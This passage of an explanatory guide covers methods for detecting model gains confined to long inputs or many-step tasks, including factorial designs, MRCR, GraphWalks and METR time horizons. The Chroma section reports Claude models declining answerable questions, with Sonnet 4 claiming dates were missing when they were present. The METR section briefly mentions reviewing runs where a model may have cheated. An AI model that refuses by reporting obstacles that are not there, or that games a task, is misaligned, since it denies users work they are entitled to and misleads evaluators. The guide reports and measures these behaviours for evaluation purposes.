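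Two settings for each of three properties give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, all with the same correct warehouse. Testing every combination is called a factorial design. The evaluator gives both models each version in a fresh conversation, then repeats the process with many other base questions. The software should score the warehouse and the rules separately, because each of the ten rules adds another way to fail.

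Here are invented scores for naming the right warehouse:

| Input | Steps | Constraints | Old → new | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | One | Few | 84 → 85 | +1 |
| Short | One | Many | 76 → 78 | +2 |
| Short | Many | Few | 70 → 72 | +2 |
| Short | Many | Many | 62 → 63 | +1 |
| Long | One | Few | 78 → 80 | +2 |
| Long | One | Many | 70 → 71 | +1 |
| Long | Many | Few | 48 → 66 | +18 |
| Long | Many | Many | 40 → 57 | +17 |

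The average gain is 9.5 points on long inputs and 1.5 on short ones, an interaction of 8 points. By coincidence, the average gain is also 9.5 points with many steps and 1.5 with one step. The number of constraints makes almost no difference, as the average gain is 5.25 points with many and 5.75 with few.

But the new model makes a large gain only when a task has both a long input and many steps. It gains 17.5 points on those tasks and 1.5 points on each of the other three combinations of input length and number of steps. It would therefore be wrong to report separate improvements on long inputs and on tasks of many steps.

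Separate benchmarks would probably miss this. Many long-input tests require only a single fact, many reasoning tests use short questions, and tests of constraints often use short inputs and few steps. In this example, all three kinds of test would show a gain of about 2 points. Even if eight benchmarks covered all eight combinations, they would also differ in subject, wording and scoring, so the evaluator couldn't tell which difference produced the larger gain.

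A factorial design also uses every item in all three comparisons. With 50 base questions, there are 400 items for comparing long with short inputs, and the same 400 serve for the comparisons of steps and constraints. Each base question appears equally often in every setting, so an unusually hard one can't make the long inputs look harder than the short ones.

### What matched items cost

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger factorial test. It uses software-generated logic puzzles in which a series of statements changes what people are wearing, eating or listening to, and the model must work out one person's final state. The puzzles cover 140 combinations of five difficulty levels, four lengths from 20 to 250 statements, and seven proportions of relevant statements.

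The design shows at which puzzle lengths two models perform differently. With 20 statements, DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved 97% of the puzzles and OpenAI's o3 solved 99%. With 250 statements, DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved 27% and o3 solved 68%. So o3's lead grew from 2 points to 41, although the shortest puzzles were too easy to show much of a lead.

The design also showed how these factors interact. Most models did worst when between a quarter and a half of the statements were relevant. This dip was deeper in difficult puzzles and largely disappeared in the longest ones. Someone who varied the proportion only in short puzzles would have wrongly expected it to matter at every length.

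The number of combinations makes such a test expensive. Kaiser and colleagues gave most open-weight models 100 puzzles per combination, or 14,000 in total, but gave the commercial models only 10 per combination. One puzzle therefore changes a commercial model's score for a combination by 10 points. Long inputs raise the cost further. *TimeStampEval* (2025) tested models on finding passages in transcripts of 100,000 to 900,000 tokens, at about $70 per run. To save money, the researchers halved the number of passages, used only one prompt layout and switched reasoning off, so they could not see whether length had a different effect with reasoning on.

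A small trial can show which properties to include in the design. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) generates algebra problems in which any one of nine properties can change while the other eight stay fixed. Five of the nine properties, and fewer than 500 problems, were enough to describe a model's strengths and weaknesses. With two settings per property, going from nine properties to five reduces the number of combinations from 512 to 32. The trial should use different models from the ones being compared, for the same reason as with difficulty.

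Some properties can't be changed independently. An evaluator who adds relevant statements to a text must either make it longer or remove irrelevant ones. In CogniLoad, when puzzles are the same length, those with more relevant statements have fewer distracting ones. This may be why puzzles with a middle proportion of relevant statements were hardest, since they combine a fair number of steps with a fair number of distractions. The difficulty setting is even less specific, because it changes the numbers of people and attributes and the complexity of the rules all at once.

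Longer puzzles also need longer answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 268 of the 350 puzzles with 250 statements because it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens for the puzzle and answer together, so those failures are weak evidence about its reasoning.

Constraints can conflict. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) combines constraints that software can check. One sets a minimum number of words per sentence, and another requires short and long sentences to alternate. If the minimum is higher than the limit for a short sentence, no answer can satisfy both, so the researchers reject that combination. As a result, a set of ten constraints may contain different kinds of constraint from a set of two. An evaluator can reduce this difference by writing the ten compatible constraints first and drawing the two from them.

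The last drawback of matched items is that they are often artificial. Few real tasks involve tracking the colour of someone's socks through 250 changes, and CogniLoad tests only step-by-step deduction that requires no outside knowledge. A new model might improve on such puzzles without improving on contracts or medical records. An evaluator can check for this by adding real tasks from the same category, with ordinary tasks as a control. If the new model improves on the long puzzles but not on long contracts, the evaluator should describe the result as an improvement at tracking changes through a list.

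## Testing for improvements that appear only with long inputs

The warehouse question in the previous section came with either 2,000 or 200,000 tokens of records. A graded series uses more than two lengths, so it also shows the length at which a new model starts to do better than the old one. The evaluator keeps the question and its evidence the same, adds surrounding text in steps, and plots both models' scores against input length.

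### Lengthening the text around a question

1. Write about 60 questions, each with a short passage that contains the answer.
2. Choose the padding, which is the text that will surround the passage, and check that it doesn't contain another answer. For Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of how models cope with longer inputs, the researchers searched the padding for the ten extracts most similar to each question and read them.
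3. Cut the padding to a series of lengths that double, from 8,000 tokens up to 512,000. For a model with a window of 1 million tokens, add a last step at about 900,000, which leaves room for reasoning and the answer.
4. Put the passage near the start for 20 of the questions, in the middle for 20 and near the end for 20. Each question keeps its position at every length.
5. Give both models the same texts in fresh conversations, and draw one line per model with length along the bottom.

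If the two models' lines stay the same distance apart as inputs get longer, the gain is general. If they overlap at short lengths and separate at longer ones, the gain is probably confined to long inputs, unless both models are close to the maximum score at the short lengths.

This design has 60 × 8 = 480 prompts, with an average length of about 240,000 tokens, so each model reads about 115 million tokens. All Things How lists an input price of $5 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7. At that price, the input costs about $575, and the answers cost extra. Testing every question in all three positions would triple the price. The longest step accounts for nearly half the cost, so an evaluator with a small budget can save the most by using fewer questions there.

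### Longer text can make an easy task harder

Long items in existing benchmarks often differ from short ones in more than length (see the previous section). Chroma's study is good evidence that length also matters by itself.

The researchers tested 18 models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. In one experiment, they hid a sentence of writing advice in a collection of essays and asked "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" They tried eight input lengths and put the sentence in 11 different positions. With short inputs, most of the models did well even when the hidden sentence shared little wording with the question. Scores fell as the irrelevant text grew, and they fell faster when the hidden sentence matched the question less closely. The position of the sentence made no notable difference.

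Chroma also used 306 questions about a user's past chats. Each question came in two versions, one with a full history of about 113,000 tokens and one with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models scored higher on the short version. Extended reasoning raised scores on both versions but didn't eliminate the difference.

Pairs like these are well suited to finding a gain that appears only with long inputs, because the short versions serve as a control. The Claude models' scores fell the most from the short versions to the long ones, mainly because the models declined to answer. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. A successor that guessed more often could score higher on long inputs without getting better at using them, so evaluators should count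 refusals separately from wrong answers.

Scores also depend on the kind of padding. They fell when the padding included one sentence that resembled the answer but was wrong, such as advice from a professor instead of a classmate, and fell further when it included four. All 18 models found the hidden sentence more easily when the researchers shuffled the essays' sentences. Tests padded with jumbled text therefore probably understate the difficulty of long real documents.

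Chroma makes software that finds the relevant parts of a large collection of text, so it benefits if people believe that models handle long inputs badly. But it published its code, and its comparison of the same question at two input lengths is hard to fault. The newest models handle long inputs much better than those of 2025, so the effect is probably smaller now than Chroma measured.

### Single facts and RULER

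In the needle-in-a-haystack test, the oldest common test of long inputs, a model must answer a question about one fact hidden in a long text. This isolates the ability to find information. Models already had almost perfect scores on the test in 2025, so it can no longer show an improvement. It was also easy because the question and the hidden fact usually shared words.

A variant called NoLiMa removes the words shared by the question and the relevant text. For example, it asks which character has been to Helsinki when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. This makes the test harder, but it also requires the model to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma reports that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-text pairs need outside knowledge of this kind. A new model that only knows more would score higher on these items at every length, so the evaluator needs the short versions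 as a control.

RULER is a set of 13 tasks that cover finding facts, following chains of references, combining information from the whole text, and answering questions. Software generates each item at a length the evaluator chooses. *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia's Stanford leaderboard of ten models, uses two of the question-answering tasks. Questions in the first can be answered from a single passage, while questions in the second require combining several. Both tasks make an item longer by adding irrelevant passages and keeping the question the same. If a new model improved on long items only in the second task, the improvement would be in combining evidence across a long text rather than in finding it.

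### Eight poems about tapirs

OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell apart nearly identical pieces of text. The model receives a long invented conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing. In the hardest version, the user makes the same request eight times, such as asking for a poem about tapirs, and gets a different response each time. Mai and Attia give this example of the final instruction: "Prepend aYooSG8CQg to the 2nd (1 indexed) poem about tapirs".

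The right answer is the code followed by an exact copy of the second poem. If the code is missing, the answer scores zero. Otherwise, software scores how closely the copy matches the right poem, from 0 to 1. The model must find all eight requests, keep them in order and copy one reply accurately, but it doesn't need to understand tapirs or poetry.

CodingFleet, a website that reproduces figures from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, gives the scores at several lengths for that model and its predecessor:

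| Length in tokens | GPT-5.4 (old) | GPT-5.5 (new) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3% | 98.1% | +0.8 |
| 8,000–16,000 | 91.4% | 93.0% | +1.6 |
| 32,000–64,000 | 90.5% | 90.0% | −0.5 |
| 64,000–128,000 | 86.0% | 83.1% | −2.9 |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% | 87.5% | +8.2 |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% | 81.5% | +24.0 |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% | 74.0% | +37.4 |

This is about as clear a confined gain as published scores can show. Up to 128,000 tokens, both models average about 91%. Beyond that, GPT-5.4's score falls steeply and GPT-5.5's falls slowly. A ceiling can't explain why the gain appears only at longer lengths, because GPT-5.4 was 14 points below the maximum at 64,000–128,000 tokens and GPT-5.5 scored 2.9 points lower still. With 64,000–128,000 tokens as the control category, the interaction at the longest lengths is 37.4 − (−2.9) = 40.3 points.

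The small changes in the first four rows are probably noise. If each row has 100 items, the formula in the previous section shows that chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points at scores near 85%. The rows also contain different conversations, which may be why GPT-5.5 scored higher at 128,000–256,000 tokens than in the row above.

An evaluator who stopped at 128,000 tokens would have found no improvement. There can be good reasons to stop early. Mai and Attia limited their inputs to 128,000 words to fit the smallest context window among the models they tested, which was 300,000 tokens. But a test limited to the smallest window can't show how a model with a larger window performs on longer inputs.

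### Walking through a graph

GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, fills the input with a network of nodes joined by one-way links. Each node has a random string of letters and digits as its name. Here is an invented item with two-character names and only seven links:

a3 → 7f, a3 → c1, 7f → 0b, c1 → 0b, c1 → e4, e4 → a3, 0b → 9d

In one kind of question, the model must list a node's parents, meaning the nodes with a link to it. The parents of 0b are 7f and c1. The other kind requires a breadth-first search (BFS), in which the model starts at one node and finds those that are a given number of links away. The nodes exactly two links away from a3 are 0b and e4. A real item has the same form but can be a million tokens long.

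The score, called F1, combines the percentage of nodes in the model's answer that are correct with the percentage of the correct nodes that the answer includes. A perfect answer scores 100%, and a partly correct answer gets partial credit.

Finding parents is mostly a search for one exact string, while BFS takes several steps, each of which depends on the nodes found in the one before. Chroma points out that in both tasks a longer input means a larger graph, which is harder to search, so a fall in the score could come from the length or from the harder search. An evaluator can separate the two by keeping the part of the graph around the starting node the same and lengthening the input with links that don't connect to it. The right answer and the number of steps needed to reach it would then be the same at every length.

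### Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used MRCR and GraphWalks in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The table below compares that model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, each using up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.6, about 256,000 tokens | Gap | Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.6, up to about 1 million tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight requests | 10.8 → 91.9 | 81.1 | 18.5 → 78.3 | 59.8 |
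| GraphWalks, parents | 81.0 → 95.1 | 14.1 | 19.4 → 47.1 | 27.7 |
| GraphWalks, BFS | 44.9 → 61.5 | 16.6 | 6.3 → 20.9 | 14.6 |

(The card's million-token GraphWalks scores average 100 long items with 100 items of 256,000 tokens. The scores in the table for long items alone come from doubling that average and subtracting the score on the shorter items. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the same calculation gives 16.3 for BFS and 48.6 for parents, exactly the figures that Anthropic published later.)

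Sonnet models are cheaper than Opus models and probably smaller, so the gaps probably reflect both progress over time and a difference in size. The card has no MRCR or GraphWalks scores for Opus 4.5, the model that Opus 4.6 replaced, but comparing two Sonnet models is also fairer. According to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.1% on MRCR at 1 million tokens. If that is right, Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 46.6 points, which is most of the 59.8-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so size explains at most a small part of that gap.

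It is more puzzling that Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 81 points on MRCR at 256,000 tokens but by only 14 on GraphWalks parents. Sonnet 4.5 already scored 81.0% on parents, so no model could beat it by more than 19 points. That ceiling explains only part of the difference, because Opus 4.6 also reduced errors by a larger proportion on MRCR. It made about an eleventh as many errors as Sonnet 4.5 on MRCR and about a quarter as many on parents.

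The scoring rules probably matter as well. A model that chose one of the eight poems at random and copied it perfectly, with the code, would average at least 12.5% on MRCR. Sonnet 4.5 scored less than that, so it must often have made other mistakes, such as leaving out the code or copying the wrong kind of text. An MRCR answer with one such mistake gets no credit, while a GraphWalks answer that misses one of three parents still scores 80%.

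Sonnet 4.5 also did better on MRCR with longer inputs than with shorter ones, which suggests that length wasn't its main problem. It may have struggled to tell eight similar requests apart at any length. The table doesn't include short enough inputs to check this, since even its shortest are over 128,000 tokens. Running MRCR at 8,000 tokens, with two requests as well as eight, would show whether Opus 4.6 improved at reading long texts, at keeping similar items in order, or only at doing both at once.

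The gap between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 grows with input length on only one of the three tests. From the shorter to the longer inputs, it grows by 13.6 points on parents but shrinks by 2 on BFS and 21.3 on MRCR. Opus 4.6 is clearly better with long inputs, but these scores are weak evidence that it is better only with long inputs.

### Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8

The step from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 in May 2026 is a better comparison because both belong to the same line. Anthropic reported these scores:

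| Test | Opus 4.7 (old) | Opus 4.8 (new) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks BFS, 256,000 tokens | 76.9 | 85.9 | +9.0 |
| GraphWalks BFS, 1 million tokens | 40.3 | 68.1 | +27.8 |
| GraphWalks parents, 256,000 tokens | 93.6 | 99.3 | +5.7 |
| GraphWalks parents, 1 million tokens | 56.6 | 83.3 | +26.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (short science questions) | 94.2 | 93.6 | −0.6 |
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad mathematics) | 69.3 | 96.7 | +27.4 |

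Scores rose by almost 28 points on GraphWalks with very long inputs, but changed by only 0.6 points on the short questions in GPQA Diamond. This is weak evidence that the gain is confined to long inputs, because GPQA Diamond is a poor control. It has 198 multiple-choice questions, so a change of 0.6 points amounts to about one question. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores are at its ceiling, and said it planned to stop reporting it.

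The olympiad result shows that the improvement wasn't confined to long inputs. An olympiad problem is only a few lines long, but solving it takes a long chain of reasoning. Opus 4.8 may have improved mainly at long reasoning, which would also help it search a large graph. The test has only six problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but a 27-point gain over ten attempts at each problem is too large to ignore.

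GraphWalks at 256,000 tokens is a better control than either, because the task is the same. On BFS, Opus 4.8 gained 27.8 points over its predecessor at 1 million tokens and 9.0 at 256,000, an interaction of 18.8 points. The old model scored 23 points below the maximum at the shorter length, so a ceiling doesn't explain the smaller gain there. The difference is much less striking if the evaluator measures improvement as the share of errors removed, which was 47% at 1 million tokens and 39% at 256,000. On parents, that share was larger at the shorter length (89%, against 62% at 1 million tokens).

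The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is confined to long inputs whether the evaluator counts points or errors. GPT-5.5 made slightly more errors than GPT-5.4 at 64,000–128,000 tokens and 59% fewer at 512,000–1 million.

### Scores in late 2026

The strongest models now get nearly perfect scores on these tests. The programmer Simon Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on eight-request MRCR at 256,000–512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000–1 million, compared with 81.5% and 74.0% for GPT-5.5. A successor to GPT-6 Astra can gain at most 3.7 points on the longest version.

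Mythos 5 scored 97.5% on GraphWalks parents at 1 million tokens and 99.96% at 256,000 tokens. Its only mistake at 256,000 tokens was to miss one node in one problem, in four of five runs of the whole test. BFS still has some room for improvement, with scores of 91.1% at 256,000 tokens and 79.4% at 1 million.

Comparing current models on long inputs therefore requires harder items. MRCR could include more than eight identical requests, and GraphWalks could require searches with more steps. The same change has to be made at every length, and models need room to improve on the short versions too.

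### Lengths, answer keys and scoring rules

One million tokens is a different amount of text for different models, because developers build their own tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI sorted its MRCR items by length, and the longest group runs from 524,000 to 1,024,000 tokens. Anthropic found that some items in that group exceeded the 1 million tokens that Claude customers can use. It tested those items on an internal version with a larger limit, and leaving them out changed the scores by less than one point. The long GraphWalks items don't fit the public limit either, so outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's million-token results.

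Mai and Attia counted words separated by spaces to avoid depending on any one company's tokenizer. If a word and its space take six characters on average, their limit of 128,000 words is about 220,000 tokens by Anthropic's estimate of 3.5 characters per token. A chart that put their results next to OpenAI's row for 128,000 tokens would compare texts of different lengths. The safest method is to give both models identical files, report the length in characters, and list each model's token count beside it.

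Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem, because they can affect one length and not another. Under the GraphWalks instructions, a model asked for a node's parents must not list the node itself. Anthropic found 24 items of under 128,000 tokens where the key included the node anyway, because it had a link to itself. If such a node also has one real parent, a correct answer scores only 67%. The million-token set had no such errors. Errors only in the short items lower the maximum score on those items, so an improvement at all lengths can look like one confined to long inputs.

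Anthropic also changed the scoring of empty answers and the wording of the BFS instruction, both of which affected good answers. In many items no node fits the question, and the published scoring rule gave zero to a model that correctly answered with an empty list. Anthropic gives that answer full marks. The original BFS instruction didn't make clear whether to list only nodes at exactly the stated distance or all nodes up to it. In the example above, a model that interpreted it the second way would list 7f and c1 as well as 0b and e4, and would also score 67%. Models interpreted the instruction differently, so some of the gap between two models' scores could come from the wording alone.

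Different testers may not apply the same corrections to their scores. Anthropic's tables, for example, take GPT-5.5's GraphWalks scores from OpenAI. Results can differ even without a known correction. For GPT-5.2 on MRCR at 256,000 tokens, an outside evaluator found 63.9%, while OpenAI reported 70.0%.

An easy way to check the answer key is to read the long and short items that several strong models all get "wrong". If the models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is probably wrong.

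### Do these tests predict work with real documents?

People rarely need a model to do exactly what MRCR tests, such as finding the second of eight poems about tapirs. The closest everyday tasks include finding the third revision of a clause in a long email thread, or the right one of several functions with the same name. A model that scores higher on MRCR should be better at those tasks, but there is less reason to expect it to write a better summary of a 500-page report.

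The tests can also give conflicting results for the same pair of models. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the BFS score at 1 million tokens rose from 16.3 to 40.3, but the MRCR score fell sharply. At most one of those changes can be a good guide to how the models compare on a particular job, and the evaluator can't know which without testing them on that job.

Anthropic seems to have moved away from such tests. The long-context sections of the system cards for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Fable 5.1 in September contain only ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write new code that behaves the same way. Anthropic says the tasks are close to practical uses of long context. After five rounds of work, each with up to 1 million tokens, Opus 5 passed 93% of the hidden checks and Opus 4.8 passed 90%.

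ProgramBench is more realistic than GraphWalks but worse at isolating the effect of input length. Some rounds are much shorter than 1 million tokens, and a higher score could come from better programming, better planning or better use of a long input. Opus 5 was 3 points ahead after both one round and five, so there is no sign that its lead grows as the work gets longer.

Mai and Attia's leaderboard includes a task closer to ordinary reading, with multiple-choice questions about the plots of English novels. The benchmark's creators replaced the names of the main characters so that a model couldn't rely on its memory of the book. But these questions have no short versions, so they can't be used to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty either.

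An evaluator can run a realistic, controlled test by asking the same question about real documents at several input lengths. For a question about the notice period in a contract, the shortest input contains only the relevant clauses, a longer one contains the whole contract, and the longest contains a folder with that contract and fifty others. The question names the parties so that only one contract answers it. If the new model improves much more with the folder than with the clauses alone, it has become better at using long inputs for this kind of work. If it improves equally with both, it has probably become better at understanding contracts.

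## Testing for improvements that appear only in tasks of many steps

Two models that look the same on single steps can perform very differently on a task of many steps, because each step is another chance to make a mistake, even when the input is short. For example, an agent asked to plan a trip, book it and file the expenses must get dozens of actions right, and one wrong date early on can spoil everything after it.

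### Small gains per step

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that it never corrects a mistake. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. A task of two steps then succeeds with probability p × p, and in general:

**Chance of completing a task of n steps = p^n**

If an old model gets 99% of steps right and a new one 99.9%, the formula gives these results:

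| Steps in the task | Old model (99%) | New model (99.9%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% | +0.9 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | +8.6 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | +53.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | +36.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.0% | 0.7% | +0.7 |

The gap is widest at about 255 steps, where the old model completes 8% of tasks and the new one 77%. On much longer tasks, the gap shrinks again because both models nearly always fail. An evaluator can therefore miss this improvement by using tasks that are too long or too short.

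The length that a model completes half the time follows from the same formula:

**Length completed half the time ≈ 0.69 ÷ (1 − p)**

This length is 69 steps for the old model and 693 for the new one. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes it about ten times greater.

Short questions are a poor way to detect such a difference. The old model has a 37% chance of answering 100 one-step questions without a mistake, and it would then look at least as good as the new one. Twenty tasks of 100 steps would easily distinguish the two models, since the old one would complete about 7 and the new one about 18.

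In percentage points, this is a confined gain, with an interaction of 53.9 − 0.9 = 53 points between 100-step and one-step tasks. But the new model has removed 90% of the failures on single steps and 85% of the failures on 100-step tasks. It hasn't learned anything special about long tasks and simply makes fewer mistakes everywhere. People with long tasks benefit either way. (A later section deals with jumps that come only from the scoring rule.)

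An evaluator can also use the formula to predict each model's accuracy on long tasks from its accuracy on single steps, then compare the prediction with the actual result. If only the new model beats its prediction, it has probably improved at something that matters mainly in long tasks, such as noticing its own mistakes. This comparison requires precise estimates of single-step accuracy, which take many items to get because both models rarely make mistakes. On 2,000 one-step items, the old model would make about 20 mistakes and the new one about 2.

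### Adding up numbers for 100 turns

Real models may not satisfy the formula's assumptions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived the same relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and then tested models on long tasks. A model can fail a long task because it plans badly, lacks some knowledge, or makes a slip while carrying out a good plan. The researchers supplied the plan and the knowledge so that they would measure only the slips.

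The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn of the conversation, it then receives one or more of these words and adds their numbers to a running total. Because the task provides both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the model only has to look up numbers and add them.

Sinha and colleagues tried this with seven open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with one word per turn and no reasoning before the answer. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its error rate had been constant, it would have been about 4.6% per turn, which doesn't fit with a nearly perfect first turn, so the models were becoming less accurate as the task went on.

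Larger models also kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller models with the same first-turn score, so a one-step test would not have shown the difference between them.

### Earlier mistakes lead to new ones

The falling accuracy could be due to the growing length of the conversation or to the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the earlier answers with prepared ones containing a set share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

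Both explanations were partly right. The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with a perfect history, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a perfect history, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and they also found it in more realistic agent benchmarks.

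When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Most leading models now reason in this way, so earlier mistakes probably lower their later accuracy less than in the models that first showed this effect. But an agent that writes files still has to work with any mistakes it left in them.

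The last experiment gave each model all its words in one turn and searched for the longest list it added up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six words. The middle column below gives the results for four reasoning models, and the last column gives the error rate per step that would produce those results if the steps were independent.

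| Model | Longest list, 80% correct | Implied errors per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 19 |

GPT-5's list is 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the implied difference in accuracy per step is less than 0.2 percentage points. No ordinary set of short questions could detect a difference that small. Some of the difference in list length may have another cause, such as how long each model tends to reason in a single answer. All four models date from 2025, and testing their successors would require longer lists.

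Sinha and colleagues describe success on this task as necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks, which have many possible actions and more than one good plan. A model that improves at running sums has become more reliable at carrying out instructions, but it may be no better at deciding what to do.

### Building a graded series of steps

The crate example from the earlier section can be turned into such a series. The evaluator gives the model the crate's starting position in a long row of numbered bays, lists 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 moves, and asks where the crate ends up.

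- **Relative moves.** "Three bays to the left" works, but "to bay 12" doesn't, because the last move alone would then give the answer.
- **Constant input length.** Every version contains 256 moves, and those that don't concern crate 17 concern other crates. The number of steps then rises while the amount of text stays the same.
- **Steps that depend on each other.** A model can add up relative moves in any order. A rule such as "if the crate is past bay 50, move it 17 to the left, otherwise 8 to the right", with different distances in every move, forces it to work out the position at every step.
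- **No shortcuts.** An agent that can run code will solve all the versions with one short program, so the evaluator has to switch code off or choose steps that a program can't do.

If the new model does better only on the longer versions, the evaluator can use the prepared histories to find out why. Both models start from the same half-finished task, once with all earlier positions correct and once with a quarter of them wrong. An equal lead in both cases suggests that the new model is more accurate per step, while a lead only after the flawed history suggests that it is less affected by earlier mistakes.

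### METR's time horizon

Most real work doesn't divide into equal, countable steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It publishes the results as time horizons and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

1. Collect self-contained tasks that software can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
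2. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and average the times of those who succeed. METR uses the geometric mean, by which one hour and four hours average to two. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. Run the model six times on each task, and have people review any runs in which it may have cheated.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. On this scale, going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from four hours to eight.
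5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take people. A model with a horizon of four hours doesn't necessarily work for four hours, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the curve's average slope implies that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) by about 1.8. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if this factor is below 1.28 for most models, because it considers human time too weak a predictor of success on that benchmark. The table compares METR's average curve with the p^n formula for a model that completes half of all four-hour tasks.

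| Human time | Constant error rate (p^n) | METR's average curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 23% |

Success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant error rate would predict, partly because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Many failures must therefore come from particular obstacles that the model can't overcome rather than from random slips.

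Agents can also correct their mistakes. Witkin's critique of the whole method, *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, one of which is that very few of the tasks punish errors. A programmer who breaks something in a test can usually fix it and carry on, which isn't true of someone who sends a wrong payment. A new model that makes fewer mistakes may therefore improve more on work where mistakes are hard to undo than its time horizon suggests.

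METR counts a task as long only if the work can't easily be split up. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, adding 2,176 numbers isn't a long task either, because several people could each add up part of the list.

### Can a horizon reveal a confined gain?

A longer time horizon doesn't by itself show that a model has improved only on long tasks, because the horizon also lengthens when the model improves on short and long tasks alike. If the whole curve of success rate against task length moves far enough to the right to turn a four-hour horizon into an eight-hour one, then with METR's average slope the success rate rises from 77% to 86% on one-hour tasks and from 50% to 65% on four-hour tasks.

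The curve can also differ from the results it summarises. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay about the first version of the data, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours, give or take 15 points, yet its official horizon was 59 minutes. The model had solved no tasks of two to four hours, and those failures lowered the curve for shorter tasks too. If a successor improved only on tasks of two to four hours, the curve would show an improvement on shorter ones as well.

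Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon do not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

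To find a gain confined to long tasks, an evaluator should group the success rates behind the curve by task length and compare both models on the same tasks. The short tasks serve as the control. The small number of long tasks limits this comparison. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). With 31 long tasks, the result on a single one still changes their success rate by about 3 percentage points.

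### Why measurement is getting harder

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's finding that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would be eight times as long in 11 months.

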